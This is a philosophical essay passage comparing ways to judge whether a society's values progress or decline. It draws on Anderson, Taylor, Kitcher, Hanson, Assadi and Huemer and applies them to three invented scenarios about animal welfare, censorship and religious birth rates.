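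Worse, a government could raise its future's rating by training people to love it. Suppose the present rates a free future at 10 and the censored future of case B at 2. The citizens of the free future, who are used to criticizing their society, rate it at 7, while people educated in the censored schools rate theirs at 10. If *w* is the weight given to the present's ratings, the free future's total is 7 + 3*w* and the censored one's is 10 − 8*w*, so the free future wins only if *w* is above about 0.27. At a weight of 0.2, the censored future wins by 8.4 to 7.6. Rejecting that result without simply giving the present more weight requires a reason to discount the censored generation's ratings, and the obvious one is how its members came to hold their values.

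## Judging a change of values by how it came about

The citizens of the censored country in case B may love it sincerely, but their schools could have made them love almost anything. That is a reason to discount their ratings whether or not order and loyalty are good values. In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (2023), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson develops this idea into a general method. To tell whether a change of norms is progress without assuming the answer she already prefers, she evaluates the process that produced it. She argues that if people changed their norms by learning or discovering something, we have reason to believe the result is progress.

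A process standard judges a change of values by how it came about. Evidence, argument and testimony from people affected by the old values count in the change's favour, while force, deceit and censorship count against it. Selection, as when one group has more children than another, counts neither way.

How a change of values came about can be evidence of whether the new values are better, as some invented figures show. Suppose that better values win an open argument 60 per cent of the time and worse ones 30 per cent, whatever the right standard of "better" is. Someone who starts undecided, at 50 per cent, should move to 67 per cent when she learns that the new values won an open argument. Now suppose a government argues first and censors only when it is losing. It will censor in 40 per cent of the cases where its values are better and 70 per cent of those where they are worse, so learning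 of the censorship should lower her estimate to 36 per cent. If the values spread through birth rates, and people with better values are no more likely to have large families, she should stay at 50 per cent. These shifts depend on the assumed gap between 60 and 30 per cent, so someone who thinks that better and worse values are equally likely to win an open argument learns nothing from how a change came about.

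### How power distorts moral judgment

The main example in Anderson's 2014 lecture *Social Movements, Experiments in Living, and Moral Progress* is the British campaign against the slave trade. According to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, she opens with John Newton, who wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace" and had tortured and killed captives as a slave-ship captain. Newton was deeply religious and had no scruples about his trade. He came to look back on it with horror only after abolitionists began to challenge it seriously.

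Her explanation is that people with power over others easily confuse what they want with what is right, especially if nobody can call them to account. Tam's *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress* quotes her phrase that power "makes people morally blind". One of her examples is the French Enlightenment thinker Condorcet, who opposed slavery. In the Prindle Institute interview *Learning from History with Elizabeth Anderson*, she points out that he thought both slavery and the subjection of women violated human rights, yet he wanted women to have equal rights at once and most slaves to wait decades for their freedom. Anderson concludes that he was biased. A reader can see the inconsistency without first deciding whether slavery is wrong, because Condorcet applied his own principle in two different ways.

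American slaveholders claimed that their slaves were happier and better treated than wage workers in the North. Anderson replies that slaves kept escaping to the North, while free workers were not moving south to become slaves. A slaveholder could recognize this as evidence against his claim without accepting any abolitionist principle.

The powerful can ignore such evidence as long as they can enforce their wishes, so Anderson thinks argument also needs what she calls contention: petitions, boycotts, strikes, escapes and rebellion. These interrupt ordinary business until the powerful have to respond, and they show how much the rules harm the people at the bottom. Tam reports that when slaves in the French Caribbean and the American South ran away, broke tools and defended themselves, the authorities took notice of their masters' abuses. They granted slaves some rights, such as free Saturday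 afternoons and a way to lodge formal complaints. In Britain, campaigners against the slave trade formed a national society in 1787, published testimony about the ships and plantations, collected signatures and boycotted sugar. Parliament outlawed the trade in 1807.

Anderson compares contention to blinding in medical trials, where neither patients nor doctors know who is getting the drug. Blinding removes a known source of error, so we trust the result more, whatever it is, though it may still be wrong. This is why she thinks her argument doesn't assume its conclusion. For example, someone who has no view on slavery yet can still think that a man who lives off slaves is a poor judge of it.

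She also recommends experiments in living, in which people try out new rules and see whether they can accept the results. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson 2014) treats the abolition of slavery as a series of such experiments, because Haiti, Jamaica, the United States and every other post-slavery society had to work out what free labour meant. It matters who interprets the results. According to Tam, white abolitionists saw falling output and shorter working hours as signs that former slaves were unfit for freedom, even though they admired men who were their own bosses. The freed people were growing food for themselves instead of sugar, recovering from injuries and spending time with their families.

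Tam doubts that British abolition fits this account. Anderson's method requires the oppressed to take part directly and equally, but nearly all the British campaigners were white, and slaves in the colonies had little voice in Britain. Animal Charity Evaluators, which studied the campaign for lessons about animal advocacy, agrees that the enslaved had a limited role in the British movement before 1807, and adds that opponents of abolition talked about slave uprisings far more than supporters did. Tam argues that many Britons already knew slavery was wrong but went along with it because national honour seemed to require the trade, until the campaigners persuaded them that honour required abolition.

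If Tam is right, the campaign is weaker evidence of progress than Anderson supposes, because a nation's sense of honour can lead it to support a slave trade as readily as to oppose one. But the public still learned something from the testimony from the ships, and few petitioners lived off slaves. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, traces the campaign's beginnings to the circumstances created by the American Revolution. That needn't count against the campaign, since chance circumstances can start an argument without determining its outcome.

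It is harder to distinguish contention from the force that a process standard is supposed to condemn, because strikes are also a form of pressure, and enslaved people in Haiti won their freedom by armed revolt. Reactionary movements march and boycott too. The useful distinction is between pressure that makes people listen and pressure that stops others from speaking. Planters could still publish pamphlets in their own defence after a sugar boycott, whereas the dissidents in case B cannot.

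### Explaining the other side's mistakes

Anderson examines who took part in a change and on what terms. The earlier philosophers Alasdair MacIntyre and Charles Taylor compare how well each side can explain the other.

MacIntyre's *Epistemological Crises, Dramatic Narrative, and the Philosophy of Science* (1977) starts with everyday shocks, such as that of a man who believes his employers and colleagues think highly of him and is suddenly fired. Hamlet faces something similar when he returns to the Danish court. To recover, MacIntyre argues, such a person needs a new account of events that explains both how he could reasonably have held his old beliefs and how they misled him so badly. The fired man would have such an account if he learned that his manager praised everybody in the weeks before a round of dismissals, but not if he merely decided that he had been a fool. MacIntyre applies the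 same idea to communities of inquirers whose theories have stopped working.

Taylor's *Explanation and Practical Reason*, a working paper from 1989, answers people who think that reason can't settle moral disputes. They usually assume that settling a dispute requires a criterion both sides accept, and the deepest disputes have none. Taylor suggests asking instead whether the move from one view to the other is a gain. He draws his model from physics. Aristotle's followers held that nothing moves without a mover, so they looked in vain for whatever kept pushing a cannonball after it left the barrel. Galileo's successors denied that continued motion needs a cause, which explained both the cannonball's flight and why the search had failed. The Aristotelians had no comparable account of how Galileo could have gone wrong.

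Sometimes the losing side sees no problem in its own theory. The older science aimed to find humanity's place in a meaningful order, so its defenders could dismiss technology as irrelevant. But they had also assumed that practical tinkering would never achieve much, so they had to explain why the new science gave people enormous power over nature, even if they didn't value that power.

One side in a moral dispute may be relying on an assumption that it can't defend once it has put it into words. Taylor's example is Pete, an eldest son who screams at his parents and feels constantly cheated. With help, he realises he has been assuming that the eldest is owed more than the others. He rejects this principle as soon as he states it, and he is confident that he has grown because he changed his mind by clearing up a confusion. Taylor thinks that opponents of women's rights were in a similar position.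 Once they admitted that women's humanity gave them some claim to equal status, they had to justify denying it by arguing that women were weaker or that the order of things required it. People could check many of these excuses, which became harder to defend over time.

Taylor's other moral example is less convincing as a change of values. In 1757 a crowd in Paris watched the torture and execution of Robert-François Damiens, who had stabbed Louis XV. The king survived, but the court convicted Damiens of parricide, because a king counted as the father of his people. The spectators knew that pain was bad, but thought a horrible punishment was needed to undo a horrible crime and restore the order of the cosmos. When people stopped believing in that order, they lost a reason to inflict such pain. This is partly a change of belief about the cosmos, like the decline of belief in witches. The example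 shows how later people can justify their practice to earlier ones, but not that the later people cared more about suffering.

The method supports only comparisons. Showing that a move from one view to another is a gain doesn't show that the new view is correct, and a third view may later improve on both. Taylor quotes MacIntyre's remark that the most we can claim is to have the best account anyone has given so far. Taylor also admits that some gaps between cultures may be too wide for such comparisons, and that we hardly understand the place of human sacrifice in Aztec life.

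### A procedure

Anderson's method and Taylor's can be combined into five steps.

1. Describe the change without praise or blame, and set aside any part of it that only reflects new factual beliefs.
2. Estimate how much of it came from persuasion, how much from fear, reward or controlled schooling, and how much from births, deaths and migration.
3. Imagine the same causes working in favour of the opposite values. If they would have succeeded just as easily, the change is no evidence for the new values.
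4. Find out whether the people who bore the costs of the old values could speak, whether their defenders could too, and whether anybody had to answer them.
5. Ask each side to explain why the other believes what it does, in terms that the other could recognise and check. If only one side can do this, its view is a gain over the other's.

The fifth step can give different results for different parts of a dispute. The divorced woman of 2000 can tell the churchgoing mother of 1900 that frightened wives seemed rare because they kept quiet, and can show her their letters. The mother might recognise this and then struggle to defend the rule that a wife must stay with a husband she fears. But the mother can reply that some couples who came through a miserable year were glad they had stayed, and that people who expect to leave may not try very hard. Many divorced people would recognise that. The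 later view probably wins on whether a wife should live in fear, but neither woman has explained away the other's view on how much a vow should weigh when nobody is in danger.

### Whether the procedure favours liberals

Free debate and a hearing for the oppressed are themselves modern liberal values, so a critic can say that the procedure will favour changes that liberals like. Case B strengthens this suspicion. The value that declines there is freedom of speech, and the decline fails the procedure's test because people lacked free speech.

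The rules for judging how a change of values came about are narrower than the values being tested, and many more people share them. They forbid lying, silencing those who could answer, and judging one's own case, but they require no particular view of marriage, God or animals. Roman law barred people from judging their own cases, and even a government that censors newspapers wants truthful reports from its own generals. People who agree on these rules disagree about almost everything else, and a change towards any of their creeds could pass. *MacIntyre, Narrative Rationality and Faith* (2001), which applies MacIntyre's ideas to religion, allows that a tradition in crisis may find its solution in another tradition, and conversion is then a gain in understanding. That could happen in either direction between secular and religious people.

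Swapping the methods of cases A and B also helps to show that the test does not merely restate liberal preferences. If the people of case A argued themselves, openly and at length, out of their attachment to free speech, the change would count in favour of their new view. If censors taught kindness to animals, the change would give no support to kindness. Liberal preferences alone would give the opposite results.

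The critic is partly right. Anderson's demand that everyone affected take part as an equal is much more contentious than a rule against lying, and many past societies would have rejected it. Some believers think that God has already settled the matter and that open argument only leads the young astray. They usually complain when a rival creed converts people by force, which suggests that they accept the rule for everyone else. If they insist that their own creed is the exception, the procedure gives them no reason to change their minds.

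Victors also write the history, and can nearly always describe their victory as correcting an error. By the thirtieth year of case B, a textbook might explain that people used to be selfish and quarrelsome and have learned better. MacIntyre requires a narrative that can claim historical truth, and the textbook's account fails this test because it omits the prisons. It also fails the fifth step, because it explains the dissidents' views in terms they would not recognise. A historian can check this if the dissidents' writings survive. If the censors burned them all, she may not be able to tell, and should say so.

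In *Trust the Process*, Sauer (2025) argues that moral change often has a direction that victors can't simply invent. He suggests asking people who have lived under both arrangements which they prefer, and says he knows of no society that gave up slavery and later wanted it back. This is too strong, since France abolished slavery in 1794 and Napoleon's government restored it in Guadeloupe in 1802. Gwern notes that torture also came back after declining. Sauer also argues that societies are never of one mind, and that the people who approved of slavery did not include the slaves. This point deals with the French example better, because the freed people of Guadeloupe had lived under both arrangements and many of them fought against going back.

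### Good values from bad processes

Sauer mainly argues against the philosopher Rahel Jaeggi, who holds that progress is a certain kind of learning, through which a society becomes better at solving its problems. He replies that such learning is not sufficient for progress, since the Nazi officials at the Wannsee conference drew on experience to solve the problem of how to murder millions of people. He thinks it isn't necessary either. When governments banned thalidomide or let gay couples marry, he says, things got better without any new capacity for solving problems. He adds that a person who gives up crystal meth is better off even if someone forced him to.

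These examples are a serious problem for anyone who defines progress by its process, but less of one for someone who treats the process as evidence, as Anderson does when she says that a good process gives us *reason to believe* that the result is progress. A bad process can still produce a good result, but nobody should rely on it to do so. We can tell that the former addict is better off from the change in his health and what he now says about it, so we don't need to infer it from how he stopped. The officials at Wannsee learned about means but did not expose their aims to argument, least of all from the Jews they planned to kill, so their conference fails the fourth step.

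A good process can also produce bad values. In the invented figures, worse values win three open arguments in ten, so anyone who trusts the winning values every time will sometimes be wrong. Anderson accepts this, just as a researcher accepts that a well-run trial sometimes gives the wrong answer. Direct evidence about the results of a change, such as whether it leaves people hungry, should also count, and it may outweigh a good or bad process.

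### The three cases

Case A passes if the argument was as open as it looks. People changed their minds against their own interests, since they accepted higher food prices. This is better evidence that they were persuaded than a change that saved them money would be. But concern for animals may have become a mark of education that people adopted for status. That is less likely if support was as strong in secret ballots as on television.

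Another doubt is that the animals could not take part. Researchers can observe what a hen avoids, and Anderson does count acts such as escape as testimony. But a hen can't correct the campaigner who speaks for her, as black abolitionists corrected white ones who offered pity to slaves who wanted rights. Farmers may also explain the change by saying that city people feel sorry for animals because they have never kept any. If people who have worked with livestock changed their views in the same way as everyone else, that explanation fails. If they didn't, the public has learned less than it thinks.

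Case B fails. Most people do hold the new values by the thirtieth year, but the same schools and punishments could have taught the opposite, and nobody was free to object. So the sincere agreement of a whole generation gives hardly any support to its values, though this doesn't show that order and loyalty are worse values than liberty.

The procedure settles very little in case C, because secular values would have spread in the same way if secular families had been the larger ones. The rise in the devout share from 40 to 57 per cent is therefore evidence of neither decline nor progress. In *Moral Teleology*, Sauer argues that the filters through which a society's morality passes from one generation to the next are not morally neutral, and that social change tends towards improvement. But the mechanisms he lists in his introduction include new insights, social movements and larger groups,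 not family size. Someone who thinks that having many children is itself a sign of good values is using survival as the standard, which is a different test.

The version of case C in which one in ten children from religious homes abandons the family's outlook is more informative. Births then raise the devout share by 17 points, and departures lower it by 6. Everyone who changed their mind moved away from religion, against the overall trend. That is some evidence for secular values if they left because of what they had seen and heard. It is much weaker evidence if they left for city jobs, or if religious communities make it hard for outsiders to join.

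## Judging values by needs met, problems solved or survival

An outcome standard judges values by what happens when people live by them, for instance whether fewer people are hungry or lonely, or whether the country still exists in three hundred years. A judge can use this standard when the way values spread gives little basis for judging them, as in case C.

Even an outcome that everyone likes may be weak evidence about the values of the people who enjoy it, because it may have other causes. If children in the country of case C are healthier after thirty years, the reason may be a new vaccine. The right comparison is with the same country had its values not changed. Nobody can observe that, so a researcher has to look for a similar country where values stayed the same.

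### Human needs

The American philosopher Ruth Macklin proposed two tests in her article "Moral Progress" (1977), which Musschenga and Meynen quote. The first, the principle of humaneness, ranks one society or era morally ahead of another if it is more sensitive to human pain and suffering, or less tolerant of them. The second, the principle of humanity, ranks it ahead if it gives more recognition to people's dignity, autonomy or intrinsic worth. Macklin looks for both in laws, customs, institutions and practices, so a government's speeches about dignity are not enough.

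People can be sensitive to suffering and still suffer a great deal. During a plague, those who nurse the sick devotedly may suffer far more than their healthy, callous neighbours, but the principle of humaneness would rank the carers higher. This keeps luck out of the judgment, but sensitivity is much harder to measure than deaths from hunger. A cruder standard would be to count the people who lack food, shelter, safety, medical care or company, and then judge how far the prevailing values are responsible.

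People of almost every creed agree that hunger and sickness are bad, so the churchgoing mother of 1900 and the divorced woman of 2000 could accept the same count. They would agree much less about dignity. The mother might say that a daughter's dignity lies in duty to her parents, and the divorced woman that it lies in choosing her own life. Musschenga and Meynen trace the principle of humaneness to utilitarian ethics and the principle of humanity to Kant's, and doubt that people from non-Western traditions would all endorse both. The principles can also conflict, for example when a doctor could spare a patient great pain only by treating him against his will, and neither settles what she should do.

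*The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), by the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell, is largely about inclusion, the extension of moral standing to more people and to some animals. Buchanan and Powell distinguish objects of charity from subjects of justice, who are owed something. A citizen with a right to poor relief, for example, can complain if it doesn't arrive, while a beggar depends on the kindness of passers-by. They think the recognition that all people are subjects of justice was perhaps the most dramatic change in moral understanding. Sauer regards inclusion as only one type of moral progress among many, and often a by-product of other gains.

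Buchanan and Powell also count it as progress when people shed moral rules that restrict them for no good reason. People can feel bound by such rules long after everyone else has stopped enforcing them. Godlovitch, whom Musschenga and Meynen quote, takes nearly the opposite view, that morality advances as people accept more obligations and leave fewer choices to taste. By his measure the mother could call the end of Sunday duties a loss, while by Buchanan and Powell's it was a gain unless the duties did some good. To settle this, one has to find out what the duties did for people rather than count rules.

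Whether a value meets people's needs may depend on their circumstances. Buchanan and Powell suggest that a norm against unmarried women having children might be worth keeping in an unjust society that would leave poor single mothers without support. Once society supports these mothers, the norm only adds to their troubles. A generation that drops the norm at that point may meet people's needs better than it would by keeping it. Its grandparents may also have been right to keep the norm under their own conditions, so neither generation's values need be worse overall.

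Conditions also affect how inclusive people are willing to be. Buchanan and Powell compare hostility to outsiders with the armour that water fleas grow when they detect signs of predators. On their hypothesis, people develop an exclusive morality when they meet cues that in our evolutionary past were associated with attack, exploitation, disease or competition for resources from other groups. A false belief that foreigners will bring an epidemic can be enough to trigger this response, and a critic can object to that belief without assuming that inclusion is good. But the hypothesis doesn't show that inclusion is good, and a cynic could accept it and conclude that generosity is only practical for people who are safe and prosperous.

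### Problems solved

Philip Kitcher starts from what morality is for. According to Musschenga and Meynen, his book *The Ethical Project* (2011) begins with our distant ancestors, who lived in small groups of mixed age and sex. Living this way required some altruism, but it was limited and fragile. Some members exploited the others, and the resulting quarrels threatened to break up the group. Kitcher calls these lapses altruism failures. People remedied them with what he calls normative guidance, the capacity to follow commands and rules, so that a hunter who didn't feel like sharing his meat would share it anyway.

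Groups tried out different moral codes. As people cooperated more successfully, they acquired new desires, which conflicted even within a single person, and they needed rules about character as well as sharing food. Kitcher says one code can be objectively better than another because it meets these needs better, and he can say this without claiming that any moral belief is true.

In *Moral Progress* (2021), he measures progress by how far people have moved away from a problem, not by how close they have come to a goal. We usually judge medicine this way. A doctor who cures an infection has improved her patient's health, although neither of them could describe perfect health. Similarly, the divorced woman doesn't need a theory of the ideal marriage to say that wives who lived in fear in 1900 had a problem, and that by 2000 some wives in that position could escape it.

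Sauer also thinks that moral progress needs no known destination. He adapts a remark by the novelist E. L. Doctorow that a driver relying on headlights can see only a short way ahead but can make the whole journey like that. Sauer argues that moral progress is possible without moral facts, and compares it with scientific progress. Some philosophers use the same comparison to support the opposite conclusion, holding that science advances by describing reality more accurately and morality by describing moral reality more accurately. But the historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued in 1962 that science could be moving away from primitive beginnings without moving towards anything.

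A new scientific theory sometimes gives up explanations that the old one provided. Chemists once thought that metals resemble each other because they all contain phlogiston, a supposed substance that escapes in burning. When they adopted the oxygen theory, they lost this explanation and for a long time had no other, but they thought the change was well worth it. When moral values change, the people who lose something may not agree that it was worthwhile. Easier divorce solved a problem for wives who were afraid of their husbands, but created one for people whose husbands or wives left them on a whim. If a later generation makes divorce hard again, it too will be able to say that it solved a problem.

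To call only one of these changes progress, somebody has to decide what counts as a problem and which problem is more serious. The number of complaints is a poor guide, because a government that locks up everyone who complains will receive very few. In *The Ethical Project*, Kitcher would settle these questions through an ideal deliberation that responds to the desires of all human beings. *Moral Progress* similarly holds that a complaint points to a real problem if people would uphold it in a conversation that included everyone affected, drew on the best available information, and aimed at an outcome they could all live with. No real conversation fully meets these conditions, though some come much closer than others. Including everyone affected brings Kitcher somewhat closer to Anderson, who wanted those who suffered under slavery to be heard in judging it.

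Musschenga and Meynen observe that a test based on morality's function seems neutral because it requires no prior moral beliefs, yet Kitcher derives a binding egalitarian ideal from it. That is a large step, because rules could stop thirty people from fighting over meat without giving them all an equal say, and many groups have kept the peace by having the weak obey the strong. Even if early rules did treat everyone equally, someone could ask why their original purpose should bind her now. Kitcher can reply that a rule which ignores some people's desires leaves part of the original problem unsolved, but this is a good reply only to people who already think those desires matter.

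Sauer counts better social conditions as moral progress, along with better norms and attitudes, and thinks that moral progress takes place mainly in institutions. If a new court system protects tenants whom most people still despise, Sauer can call that moral progress even though prevailing values haven't changed. We therefore can't tell whether values have declined just by looking at the state of the institutions.

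### Survival

In the May 2024 post *I Fear Maladaptive Culture*, Hanson worries that cultural evolution, not reason, drives most of the rapid change in norms. A culture is maladaptive if its norms make it less likely to last. Judging values by this standard doesn't depend on whether anybody likes them.

He often calls the problem cultural drift, a narrower term than value drift. In a reply to a reader on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he says he means change that selection doesn't constrain. His fullest short statement of the problem is *Our Big Oops*, an undated post on the same blog, which goes roughly as follows.

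1. People owe their success to copying one another's behaviour, while selection removes the groups that copy bad habits.
2. This works only if there are many different cultures and selection among them is strong, compared with how fast conditions change and how fast cultures drift.
3. Three hundred years ago there were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, which changed slowly. War, famine and disease destroyed many that went astray, and their neighbours replaced them.
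4. Since then most of them have merged into one world culture led by a single elite, conditions have changed much faster, and cultures hardly ever die.
5. So the norms that individuals can't easily vary on their own, such as those about family size, have probably been drifting away from what would keep the culture going.

Hanson excludes technology and business practices because firms can still try different methods and fail. Another of his posts, *Abstraction Worsens Drift*, suggests that some of the random changes arise because people infer general norms from particular things they see others do, and each person infers something slightly different. This would produce something like the random steps in Schwitzgebel's model. However far a society's numbers drift in that model, nothing happens to it, but in Hanson's account the society may die out. Its disappearance would be a fact that doesn't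 depend on any generation's opinion of itself, which Schwitzgebel's model doesn't include.

One reader asked Hanson how a value could be maladaptive at all, given that people use values to judge everything else. Hanson replied that a family line without adaptive behaviour soon dies out, so anyone who wants to achieve something through distant descendants needs those descendants to exist. The argument is strong because it applies to people of every creed. The mother of 1900 and the divorced woman could both accept it if they cared about the distant future.

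However, it makes survival a condition of success rather than a measure of it. Another reader preferred a short-lived culture of freedom and tolerance to a longer-lived one with bad values. Suppose a culture would last 300 years as it is, and its members value life in it at 10 a year. They could make it last 3,000 years by adopting norms they dislike, but they would value that life at only 0.5 a year. By their own estimate, the short history is worth 3,000 and the long one 1,500, so they should refuse the change. If they valued the new life at 2 a year, the long history would be worth 6,000 and they should accept. Hanson himself writes of a trade-off between promoting values that are probably maladaptive and promoting adaptation. How much a culture should give up to last longer depends on its other values.

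The forecast is also uncertain. Hanson points out that small religious groups such as the Amish and the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews) have been doubling every twenty years and at that rate would dominate the world in a few centuries. If 400,000 people, about the number of Amish in North America, doubled every twenty years, they would number about 13 billion after three centuries. If each doubling took thirty years, they would number only about 410 million. Readers of the blog objected that these groups depend on the rich societies around them, and that nobody should project one trend through three centuries of new technology. Hanson answered that he had called it a straightforward projection because it was naive. He doesn't think it is very likely, but he thinks it is likelier than any other specific scenario.

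Hanson doesn't present it as a happy ending, because he expects the heirs to build another rich, peaceful world culture, which would drift too. The remedies he considers include splitting the world into many small, insular groups, and reviving poverty, war and disease, which he says would have "obviously severe costs". Anyone who judged values only by survival would have no reason to call those costs severe, so Hanson must be using some other measure too.

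### Fitness and values that nobody wants

Strong selection may produce values that nobody would choose, even if weak selection allows values to decay. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi, a researcher at the Center for the Governance of AI, calls a future evolutionary if competition pushes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. His historical example is the spread of farming. Farmers got more food from the same land than foragers did, so they were more numerous and tended to win fights over territory. They outlasted the foragers despite living the poorer lives that Hanson describes, and not because anyone had compared the two ways of living and preferred farming.

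Competition can change what people value as well as how they live. Assadi imagines a civilisation spreading through space, in which groups that devote all their resources to copying themselves and claiming territory gradually outcompete groups that use some for other things. In another example, the world's main inhabitants are digital minds that easily copy and modify themselves and compete for work. Each generation might be a little more committed to its job than the last. If their descendants found a way to stop competing and choose the future deliberately, they would choose according to values that competition had already shaped. Assadi mentions an extreme case from Bostrom, in which such minds stop being conscious because consciousness doesn't help them compete.

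Other writers call this danger value erosion. Assadi doesn't claim that an evolutionary future would be bad, and he notes that the present world, which evolutionary processes largely made, contains many good things. But he treats fitness and moral desirability as different properties, and says it would be strange to assume without argument that they always go together. Hanson's argument gives a reason to want values that are fit enough to survive, but not the fittest possible values.

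Assadi thinks there are three ways to avoid such a future. A world government could ban practices that win competitions but that nobody wants, states could agree among themselves not to use them, or defence could become so much easier than attack that a group could safely ignore its rivals. The Andaman islanders, for example, kept their way of life partly because farmers could not at first reach them by sea. Someone who gives each of these a 30 per cent chance of happening even if the others fail, and who thinks an evolutionary future is certain if all three fail, would put its probability at 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 per cent, before allowing for the chance that humanity dies out first. The 30 per cent figures are invented, and the result is very sensitive to them.

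A world government might prevent competition from eroding people's values, but it might also impose values that are just as hard to escape. Assadi cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that a totalitarian world government might last much longer than past dictatorships because it could stagnate without falling behind anyone and its rulers would see no better way of life elsewhere.

### The three cases

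| Standard | Case A, concern for animals | Case B, censorship | Case C, family and faith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human needs | Small loss, or large gain if animals count | Loss of freedom and probably of safety | More care, less freedom |
| Problems solved | Gain for people whom farming already troubled | Loss, since complaints are only hidden | Depends on whose complaints weigh more |
| Survival | Little difference | Depends on whether there are rivals | Gain, if enough children stay |

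In case A, food becomes more expensive. Suppose this makes two million poor people worse off by one unit each, and spares each of 200 million animals suffering that would count as one unit in a person. If an animal's suffering has *a* times the weight of a person's, the net gain in millions of units is 200*a* − 2, so the change is for the better if *a* is above 0.01. Macklin's principle of humaneness mentions only human beings, so *a* is zero under it and the change is a small loss. Buchanan and Powell, who list better treatment of some animals among their examples of progress, would set *a* higher. But the country argued for thirty years about how much weight an animal's suffering should have, so the farmers and the campaigners will choose different values of *a*.

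Kitcher's ideal conversation among human beings doesn't settle the question either. The participants can weigh the relief of people who were already uneasy about what they ate against the farmers' losses, but they consider the hens only if somebody speaks for them. By the survival standard, the hens don't matter. A country that eats less meat may feed more people from the same land, which would be an advantage by that standard even if its farmers treated the remaining animals worse.

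If the censors in case B fed everyone well, someone who counted only food and shelter could find nothing wrong. By Macklin's principle of humanity, the country would still have declined, because a government that punishes people for speaking gives little recognition to their autonomy. Censorship may also make famine more likely, which matters even to someone who puts order above liberty. The economist Amartya Sen has argued that no independent democracy with a reasonably free press has had a substantial famine, partly because newspapers report shortages early and governments fear the voters.

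In Kitcher's terms, the censors have hidden the dissidents' problem without solving it. Whether censorship fails the survival standard is less certain. If the rest of the world is free, officials in a censored country may hide failures until it falls behind. But if every country censors, or a single government rules them all, there may be no rival to fall behind, and Caplan's argument suggests that the system could last. Censorship could therefore fail the survival standard in one country but meet it if it were universal.

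The standards differ most in Case C. Larger families may mean that fewer old people live alone and more workers support each pensioner, and a secular neighbour could recognise both as needs met. But a daughter who wants to live differently may find it harder to leave, which counts against the change by the principle of humanity. Kitcher would want both the lonely old man and the daughter in the conversation. Whether they could agree on an outcome both can live with probably depends more on how the majority treats people who depart from its customs than on its size.

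Survival seems to favour the devout, since they have twice as many children, but values also spread by persuasion. The devout start at 40 per cent of young adults and have 8 of every 14 children in the next generation. If nobody joins them from outside, they need to keep 5.6 of those 8, or 70 per cent, to hold their share. If more than three in ten of their children leave, secular values spread even though secular families are smaller. A reader of Overcoming Bias makes a similar point about medieval cities, where deaths outnumbered births but which grew because people kept arriving from the countryside. A secular culture could last in the same way as long as children from religious families kept joining it.

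By the survival standard, contempt for strangers would be just as good as duty and faith if large families taught it instead and all their children held to it. A devout reader may be glad that her values appear likely to survive, but if she would not also welcome the spread of contempt, survival is not really her standard.

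## Judging values by moral truth or by what people would accept on reflection

The devout reader who would not also welcome the spread of contempt probably thinks that duty and faith are right and contempt is wrong, whatever anybody believes. She is then using the moral realist's standard, under which later values are worse than ours if they are further from the moral truths.

Judging values by moral truth favours no generation in advance, since the truth might lie closer to the values of 1900, of today or of 2100. But nobody can check moral truth directly, so a woman who asks whether her grandchildren's values will be further from it has only her own moral judgment to go by. In practice, she will measure how far their values are from hers. To predict whether values will get better or worse by this standard, she would also need to know whether people tend to get closer to moral truth over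 time.

### Whether people are learning moral truths

In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016), the philosopher Michael Huemer argues that values have moved toward moral truth as societies have become more liberal. By liberalism he means treating people as moral equals, respecting their dignity and opposing gratuitous coercion and violence. Past societies honoured conquerors, and medieval governments executed people for gossip or for stealing cabbages. Aristotle saw nothing wrong with waging war to capture slaves, but slavery is now illegal in every country. Europe's murder rate has fallen from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3. No country was a democracy by modern standards in 1800, but about half were by 2010. Huemer thinks this can't be a random walk, because the changes fit a single coherent outlook, have gone in the same direction for centuries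 and have reached almost every society.

He explains the trend as slow learning. People can grasp some moral truths by thinking, much as they grasp mathematical ones, but emotion, upbringing and evolved instincts distort their judgment. Few people can reject their whole culture, but it is much easier to disagree with a little of it. In every period, some people are slightly less biased than the rest, notice a few of their society's errors and campaign against them. The next reformers grow up with those errors corrected and can notice ones that the earlier reformers missed. John Locke argued in 1689 against persecuting people for their religion but still refused to tolerate atheists. Once people accepted toleration for all believers, they could see that atheists deserved it too.

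Huemer thinks reformers tend to win because they are more rational than their opponents and more likely to be writers, professors or leaders. But educated people can spread errors just as effectively. In the early twentieth century, many scientists, professors and social reformers campaigned to sterilise people they considered unfit, and about thirty American states passed laws allowing it. Huemer could reply that later reformers corrected this. But the influence of educated reformers made values worse for decades, which is long enough to matter for a forecast of values in 2060.

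In *Testing Moral Progress*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that wealth explains the trend better. Countries' values differ mainly on two factors, and one of them closely follows national wealth. Richer countries score higher on it, a country's score rises as it grows richer, and unusual jumps in wealth bring unusual jumps in the score. If people were learning moral truths, they should also be learning from people in other countries, and it would be hard to explain why countries still differ so much. Huemer considers the idea that security makes people liberal, and objects that the secure aristocrats of the past were not liberal. But Hanson points out that rich societies can differ from poor ones in ways that rich people don't differ from their poorer neighbours. For example, rich people save more than others in the same country, but rich countries don't save more than poor ones.

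A realist might accept Hanson's figures and say that societies learn moral truths as they grow richer, because wealth gives people schooling and time to think. Other explanations of why values changed leave less room for learning. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill note that Britain pressed many countries to give up the slave trade, and that Germany and Japan embraced democratic values after the Second World War. In 1890, after intense pressure from the federal government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Countries that want peace and trade also have reasons to adopt their partners' norms. The whole spread of liberal values may have depended on who industrialised first and who won the wars of the twentieth century.

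Campaigners also imitate one another. The American movements for racial and sexual equality both appealed to rights, and independence in one colony encouraged people in others. Huemer argues that separate explanations for each change would require a great coincidence, but the coincidence would be smaller if the changes helped to cause one another. He also finds it hard to think of any issue on which attitudes have moved the other way. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest several, at least from a utilitarian point of view, including imprisonment and factory farming, which Gwern also mentions. Huemer's figures on democracy end in 2010, and some countries have become less democratic since then.

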